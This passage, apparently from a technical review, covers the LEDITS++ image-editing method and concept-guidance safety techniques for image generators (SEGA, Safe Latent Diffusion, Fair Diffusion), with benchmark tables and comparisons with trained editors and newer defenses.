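Brack and colleagues tested the masks on 4,983 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. For each of 29,307 objects, they used the object's name as the edit and compared the resulting mask with the human outline. The overlap of the two masks matched the outlines clearly better than either mask alone, and nearly as well as CLIPSeg, a model built to find objects from text. However, they based the threshold on the size of each object's bounding box, which a user would have to guess. The test also covered only objects already in the picture, not places where a new object should go.

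In a further experiment without the masks, the edits still matched their descriptions well, but the rest of the picture changed more. This suggests that the guidance makes the edit while the masks mostly protect everything else. Users can also supply their own mask, which helps when words are not precise enough, for example to pick out one orange among several.

### Speed and reconstruction error

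The researchers compared LEDITS++ with six other methods, all using Stable Diffusion 1.5. They timed how long each method took to turn a photograph into an oil painting on an A100 graphics card, and they measured reconstruction error on 100 COCO photographs.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|
| SDEdit | 0.81 | 2.10 |
| Imagic | 0.58 | 349.98 |
| DDIM inversion | 0.22 | 37.23 |
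| Pix2Pix-Zero | 0.20 | 56.78 |
| DiffEdit | 0.13 | 27.65 |
| Edit-friendly DDPM | 0.00 | 10.36 |
| LEDITS++ | 0.00 | 1.78 |

Imagic is slow because it trains the model on each photograph before editing it. LEDITS++ is faster than edit-friendly DDPM mostly because it takes 40 steps in total instead of 164. Its time of 1.78 seconds is for a single edit, which takes 60 runs of the network with 20 steps in each direction. Three edits at once would take 100 runs, because each concept needs its own estimate.

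The error is zero for the latent, but not for the photograph. Stable Diffusion loses some detail whenever it compresses a picture into a latent and expands it again, and inversion can't restore that detail.

### Three edits on one face

The main test of simultaneous edits used 100 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. None of the people had glasses, a smile, a hat, wavy hair or earrings. Each method added three of these five attributes at once, in all ten combinations and with ten random seeds, producing 10,000 pictures per setting. Brack and colleagues scored the results automatically with CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text, and LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look. A good method has a high CLIP score and a low LPIPS score.

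LEDITS++ best balanced making the edits with preserving the original photograph. Only LEDITS++ and edit-friendly DDPM reliably reached an average CLIP score above 0.25, and edit-friendly DDPM changed the photographs more. Manual inspection suggested that all the edits had succeeded when the score was above that level. Pix2Pix-Zero and Imagic often missed some of the edits or altered the whole picture. The researchers averaged the CLIP scores of the three attributes, so one strong edit could partly hide a weak one. People did not count how often all three attributes appeared together, as they had in the SEGA face study.

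### TEdBench and the 72 candidates

People judged the results on TEdBench, a set of 100 pictures with editing instructions that Imagic's developers had used. The researchers also made TEdBench++, a revised version with 120 entries. They corrected spelling mistakes such as "enterance", replaced nonsensical instructions, such as one asking for a standing animal to stand, and added instructions for object removal, style changes and multiple edits.

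| Method and base model | Success, TEdBench | LPIPS, TEdBench | Success, TEdBench++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 55% | 0.56 | 58% |
| LEDITS++, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 75% | 0.28 | 79% |
| Imagic, Imagen | 83% | 0.59 | – |
| LEDITS++, SD-XL | 84% | 0.33 | 87% |

On the same base model, LEDITS++ succeeded on 20 more of the 100 pictures than Imagic. With stronger models the difference was a single picture, but this is weak evidence about the editing methods because the base models differed. Imagen, Google's image generator, was not public, so Brack and colleagues had to use results that Imagic's developers had selected. The much lower LPIPS scores are better evidence for LEDITS++, because they cover only pictures that both methods edited successfully and so can't be the result of leaving pictures unedited.

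For each entry, the researchers generated 72 candidates with LEDITS++, from three seeds and 24 combinations of settings, and picked the best one by hand. A success rate of 75% therefore means that someone choosing among 72 results will find a good one for three quarters of the tasks. It does not show how often a single attempt works. The researchers gave Imagic 108 candidates on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the comparison there is reasonably fair.

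In another study, people saw the original picture and two successful edits, and chose the edit more similar to the original. They chose LEDITS++ over Imagic in 60% of cases, a smaller lead than expected from the LPIPS scores. Brack and colleagues attributed this to the question, since some people may have compared the main object and others the background.

### The giraffe and the cat

That ambiguity reflects a real difference between the methods. When asked for "a standing cat", LEDITS++ made a sitting cat stand up and preserved the background, but the cat's fur color and tail changed. The mask protects only the area outside it. Inside, the model has to draw a new cat, and the word "cat" doesn't specify what the one in the photograph looks like. Imagic trains on the photograph to learn the particular animal, so it tends to preserve the cat but change its surroundings. A more detailed description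 helps LEDITS++, and a separate technique that learns a new "word" for the individual animal can also help. Stronger settings make the edit more likely to succeed but also change more of the picture.

Other failures come from the base model. When LEDITS++ used Stable Diffusion 1.5, it could not make a giraffe sit. The researchers then generated 100 pictures with that model from the prompt "a photo of a sitting giraffe", and none showed a sitting giraffe. SD-XL could generate one, and the edit worked when LEDITS++ used that model.

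Large changes of shape are difficult too. *TurboEdit* (2024) reports examples in which LEDITS++ failed to add a top hat or turn a man into a woman. The residuals may be part of the reason, since they keep restoring the original structure where the new shape should go.

### Comparison with editors trained on instructions

Most of the leading image editors are now trained to edit a photograph according to an instruction such as "remove the car". Kumari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Image Editing Model Without Image Editing Pairs*, explain that this training usually needs many pairs of before-and-after pictures, which are rare online. Early developers therefore produced the pairs with training-free methods such as Prompt-to-Prompt, and the trained models could learn those methods' mistakes.

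In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared LEDITS++ with trained editing models on six kinds of single edit. They scored the results with EditReward, a model that estimates human preferences. Higher scores are better, and scores can be negative.

| Editor | Adding objects | Removing objects | Changing attributes | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEDITS++ | −0.30 | −0.97 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
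| MagicBrush | −0.78 | −0.85 | −0.80 | −0.27 |
| InstructPix2Pix | −0.45 | −0.80 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext | 1.16 | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| Nano Banana | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.37 |

LEDITS++ came last on average, far behind the editors from 2025. Those editors have much better image generators, so the gap does not measure the editing method alone. But InstructPix2Pix, which is older than LEDITS++ and builds on Stable Diffusion, scored higher too. Adding objects was the only task where LEDITS++ beat both older editors, and removal was its weakest task, as it had been for SEGA. LEDITS++ also takes concepts instead of instructions, so its scores depend partly on how someone translates the instructions into concepts.

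LEDITS++ has done better against other training-free methods. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Refinement Is Inherently Editable*, tested it with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on nine kinds of edit. Its pictures matched the requested text better than those of five other methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, with a CLIP score of 26.2 compared with 25.6 for the next best. But three of the five preserved the background better, although preservation had been one of the main advantages claimed for LEDITS++. Chen and colleagues' own new method, which uses a different kind of generator, did better on both measures. All the test pictures came from that generator, so the results may not fully apply to photographs.

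Trained editors also have trouble with preservation. Li (2026), in *Dual-Channel Attention Guidance for Training-Free Image Editing Control in Diffusion Transformers*, found that Qwen-Image-Edit often changed parts of a picture that it should have left alone. Adjusting the model's attention during generation, without further training, reduced the LPIPS difference between the original and edited images from 0.352 to 0.254. Weaker edits could account for some of that reduction, since LPIPS also counts the changes the user wanted.

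LEDITS++'s distinctive strength was making several edits at once, which remains difficult for trained editors. The alternative is to make one edit after another, but Huang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *ParallelEdits*, point out that later edits can undo earlier ones and errors accumulate. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) measured this over three successive edits. GPT-Image-1's success rate for removing objects fell from 70% on the first edit to 59% on the third, and Qwen-Image-Edit's fell from 71% to 55%. Success rates for color changes fell much less.

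Quattrini, Zaccagnino and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave trained editing models all the edits in a single instruction. FLUX.2 [klein] 9B had an average background error of 8.6 on pictures with about three edits each, and 27.1 on a harder set with an average of 8.5 edits. Qwen-Image-Edit did about as badly, while Gemini 3 Pro Image's error rose only from 7.2 to 13.1. Making the edits one at a time did not help. On the harder set, a smaller version of FLUX.2 [klein] had an error of 26 with a single instruction and 29 to 31 with successive edits.

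Quattrini and colleagues proposed a remedy that resembles LEDITS++. They gave each edit its own mask and limited how far that edit's text could influence the rest of the picture. This halved the larger model's background error on the harder set, to 13.9, and made the individual edits more accurate. They did not test LEDITS++, and their masks came from people or from a separate model that outlines objects, rather than from the editor's own signals as in LEDITS++. Their results therefore support using one mask per edit more than they support LEDITS++'s way of computing it. With FLUX.2-Dev, the largest model they tried, the masks made individual edits more accurate but increased the background error from 19.2 to 22.5.

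## How far concept guidance makes image generators safer (2023 to 2026)

SEGA often failed to remove ordinary objects completely, but it was much better at keeping out harmful content. The paper *SEGA* tests the method on I2P, the benchmark of real prompts that tend to produce disturbing images, using Safe Latent Diffusion's classifiers and list of unsafe terms. The share of flagged images fell from 38% to 11% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 38% to 15% on DeepFloyd-IF, which generates pixels directly instead of a compressed latent. The settings were chosen to resemble Safe Latent Diffusion's Strong setting, which had left 13% of images flagged on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so SEGA's simpler formula works about as well.

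With guidance, the classifiers still flagged between 4% (sexual content) and 19% (shocking images) of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Guidance also worked less well on some prompts. In the expected worst batch of ten images, the classifiers still flagged 68% on Stable Diffusion and 84% on DeepFloyd-IF.

### Eleven models

Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, repeated the test on 11 models and compared SEGA with negative prompting. They generated over 1.5 million images. The table gives the share of images that the classifiers flagged for eight of the models.

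| Model | No guidance | Negative prompting | SEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38% | 16% | 11% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 36% | 14% | 11% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35% | 13% | 9% |
| Stable Diffusion tuned for sexualised images | 51% | 29% | 17% |
| AltDiffusion | 34% | 12% | 12% |
| MultiFusion | 31% | 6% | 4% |
| Paella | 55% | 40% | 27% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 38% | 19% | 15% |

SEGA and negative prompting both helped on every model, and SEGA always did at least as well. Its lead was only 3 to 5 percentage points on seven of the 11 models, but it was 12 and 13 points on the two models that produced the most flagged images. The researchers tuned SEGA's settings but did not tune negative prompting, which may explain part of the lead. They also thought SEGA changed the pictures less, but supported this only with examples.

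MultiFusion had the lowest rate of flagged images, although it uses the same image generator as Stable Diffusion 1.4, which still had 12% of its images flagged when SEGA was applied. The main difference is MultiFusion's more capable text encoder, the component that turns words into numbers for the network. Brack and colleagues concluded that guidance works better when the encoder better captures the meaning of the unsafe terms. AltDiffusion also has a different encoder but did no better than Stable Diffusion, so changing the encoder is not enough by itself.

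Paella's high rate surprised the researchers, because its training images also came from LAION-5B. They warned that the classifiers were not designed for generated images and that an image's style or quality might affect the result. In addition, the I2P prompts came from users of Stable Diffusion. Differences between models are therefore less reliable than differences between methods on the same model.

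### The argument for keeping harmful training data

Brack and colleagues answer yes to the question in the paper's subtitle, whether there can be "value in reflecting the world's ugliness". They argue that a model has to learn what inappropriate content looks like before a user can instruct it to avoid that content. They conclude that training on such data and guiding the model afterwards is better than relying on filtering alone. In their view, filtering the training data achieves little and can make the model worse at other things. It also imposes one standard on everyone, although people disagree about what is inappropriate and their standards change. Guidance lets an operator change the standard by editing a list of terms instead of training a new model.

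They cite Stable Diffusion 2.0 as evidence that filtering achieves little. The classifiers flagged 36% of its images, slightly fewer than the 38% for version 1.5. But its developers had filtered out only sexual images, and on the sexual prompts, the rate fell from 29% to 23%. The two versions also have different text encoders, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of filtering.

The results also don't favor guidance without filtering. With SEGA, the filtered Stable Diffusion versions 2.0 and 2.1 did as well as version 1.5 or slightly better. In Safe Latent Diffusion's earlier test of nudity by country, filtering and guidance worked best together.

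In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), again including Schramowski, trained the same flow-matching model several times and changed only the training images. Each training set had about 8 million images, of which between 0% and 9.6% were unsafe. They then generated 10,000 images with each model, using 9,000 prompts meant to elicit harmful content and 1,000 safe ones.

With no flagged images in the training set, 16.6% of the generated images were unsafe. The rate was 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, as in the original collection, and 26.4% with the highest share of unsafe training images. Filtering the original collection prevented about a fifth of the unsafe images, with no measurable loss of quality. On safe prompts, the rate was about 1% for every model.

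These results contradict the concern about quality but confirm that filtering is not enough. Even after the researchers removed every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the generated images were unsafe. They suspect that the model can combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. Filtering worked best against nudity and sexual content and had no clear effect on hate or self-harm. Further training on entirely safe pictures also reduced filtering's benefit, raising the filtered model's rate of unsafe images from 16.6% to 25.3%.

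Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining filtering, a safer text encoder and defenses against harmful prompts. For openly released models, they consider changes to the training more durable than guidance, which anyone who has the model can switch off. Friedrich, Schramowski and Kersting had all co-written the 2023 paper in which they preferred guidance to filtering alone.

SEGA was no less effective on the versions of Stable Diffusion trained on filtered data, which suggests that guidance can work without many harmful training examples. On the sexual prompts, it reduced flagged images by 83% on both version 1.5 and the filtered version 2.0. However, version 2.0 still generated such images without guidance, so it had evidently learned the concept despite the filter.

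Guidance can fail on models that have undergone unlearning, which is extra training meant to make them forget a concept. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) added Safe Latent Diffusion to four versions of an unlearned model. On nudity prompts, it raised the share of safe images by at most five percentage points, and in one version not at all. Guidance had little effect because the unlearned models no longer responded to the explicit terms it relies on, though they could still generate harmful images.

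The results for violence were better than the paper's title suggests. Guidance raised the share of safe images from 19% to 58% in the version with the weakest unlearning, but the share fell from 61% to 56% in the version with the strongest.

Brack and colleagues' claim therefore holds only if the name of a concept still changes the model's noise estimate. Unlearning is meant to break that link, while filtering only reduces the number of training examples of the concept. A direct test would apply guidance to models that differ only in their filtering. Friedrich and colleagues did not do this, but they have made their models available to researchers, so someone else could.

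The disagreement over standards is a good reason to offer guidance, but it doesn't justify keeping all harmful data. A developer could filter out the data almost nobody wants and let each operator decide how to handle the rest.

### Fair Diffusion

Guidance can also change who appears in a picture. In *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) used SEGA to balance the numbers of men and women in pictures of people at work. They first compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1.8 million of its training images, covering 150 occupations. The model exaggerated the gender imbalance in the training images for 56% of the occupations and reduced it for 22%.

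Fair Diffusion looks up the occupation in a table of instructions. It then randomly either adds the concept "female person" and removes "male person" or does the reverse, with equal probability. The user's prompt stays the same, and so does most of the picture.

The researchers aimed for a share of women between 46% and 54%. They divided the occupations into those with too many women and those with too many men. Each group's median was well outside that range without guidance and inside it with Fair Diffusion. Individual occupations still varied. "Dishwasher" was especially difficult because the model often drew the machine instead of a person.

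Because the choice is random, only about a quarter of batches of ten pictures would contain exactly five women and five men, even if every edit succeeded. *FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by recording what the model had already generated and using that record to steer the next picture.

Kang and colleagues also retested Fair Diffusion. On Stable Diffusion 2, it reduced gender bias by 34.5% with simple prompts but by only 2.7% with prompts describing more complex scenes. On the newer SDXL, it reduced bias by 38% with complex prompts, so the weakness depends heavily on the model. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the paper reports bias scores above 0.7, although by its own definition the score cannot exceed 0.5 when the target is an even split.

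Fair Diffusion requires someone to choose the target proportions for each group. Friedrich and colleagues used an even split in their experiment, but an operator could instead match a country's employment statistics or deliberately show more of an underrepresented group. The researchers don't recommend a particular proportion and want users to have control. In a commercial service, though, the provider would probably choose the settings, and users might not know what they were. The method also needs categories that the model can represent. Instructions to generate non-binary people gave unreliable results, and the classifier used for the evaluation recognized only men and women.

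### When unsafe concepts work against each other

Safe Latent Diffusion and SEGA's safety tests combine all kinds of harm in one list. *When Safety Collides* shows how much this can weaken protection by applying Safe Latent Diffusion to sexual and violent prompts and varying the terms the method was supposed to avoid. The table gives the share of harmful images.

| Terms to avoid | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
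|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

On sexual prompts, guidance away from sexual content eliminated almost all harmful images, while guidance away from all seven categories left nearly half the images harmful. Guidance away from hate alone produced more harmful images than no guidance. The directions for different harms partly cancel out, so a combined direction may barely change a value that the direction for the right category would change a lot.

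The researchers' fix computes a separate direction for each category at every step and uses only the one closest to the prompt's direction. With seven categories, this takes nine noise estimates per step instead of three. On I2P, the harmful share was 10.2%, compared with 12.7% for Safe Latent Diffusion's Max setting. On T2VSafetyBench, a harder set of prompts, the share fell from 25.2% to 9.8%. Image quality hardly changed. SEGA can also give each category its own direction and threshold, but adding all the directions could bring back the conflict.

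### Comparison with newer defenses

Safe Latent Diffusion performed well in the same I2P test, scoring 12.7%, compared with 42.2% for unguided Stable Diffusion 1.5. SAFREE, a newer training-free method that removes unsafe meaning from the numerical representation of the prompt, scored 20.0%. SafetyDPO, which retrains the model, scored 13.7%.

Guidance is less reliable when people deliberately word their prompts to get past it. Two papers rank two older methods in opposite order on the same set of such prompts for nudity. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that 76% of images were safe with Safe Latent Diffusion and 36% with SAFREE. In *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), 48% of attempts succeeded against Safe Latent Diffusion and 28% against SAFREE. Different settings are a likely reason, since the choice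 of terms alone can change Safe Latent Diffusion's result on sexual prompts from 3% to 49%.

Both papers propose methods that do better. Na and colleagues use a classifier to check what the finished picture is likely to show, and adjust the prompt's representation as the image forms. This made 79 to 92% of the images safe and kept them closer to the originals than Safe Latent Diffusion did. But the main test scored the images with the same nudity detector that had guided them. The method needed 45 gigabytes of graphics memory, or half that at lower numerical precision, compared with 13.5 for Safe Latent Diffusion.

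*Decoupled Safety Control* keeps Safe Latent Diffusion and adds a decision at each step about whether to intervene further, how strongly, and which harmless parts of the prompt to protect. With this addition, the share of successful attempts fell from 48% to 9%.

Most of these tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on I2P and found that 25% of images from FLUX.1 Dev and 46% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe. SAFREE reduced the rate to 37% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but raised it to 30% on FLUX.1. Xue and colleagues' own method, which trains small additional networks to find and change harmful features inside the model, reduced the rate to 12% on FLUX.1 and 26% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

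None of these comparisons includes SEGA. Safe Latent Diffusion is the closest substitute, but its results on older models may not hold for FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Misuse, censorship and inherited bias

The same formula can produce the content it is meant to prevent. *SEGA* warns that a user could reverse the direction and guide a picture toward inappropriate material. Friedrich and colleagues similarly warn that someone could use Fair Diffusion to make a model's output more biased and less diverse.

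Suppression can also be abused. The list of unwanted concepts is ordinary text, so an operator could add a political symbol or a protest as easily as "nudity". Guidance can suppress lawful content. When Na and colleagues used Safe Latent Diffusion to remove Van Gogh's style, the share of pictures in which an AI model recognized that style fell from 100% to 60%. Users can see when a filter has replaced a picture with a black image, but guidance returns a plausible picture, so they may never notice that something is missing.

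Edits also inherit the associations that the base model has learned. *SEGA* limits its gender edits to male and female because Stable Diffusion's representation of gender is limited. It warns that the model also links gender with other features in ways that can reinforce stereotypes. An edit meant only to turn a male firefighter into a woman may therefore change other things about the person.
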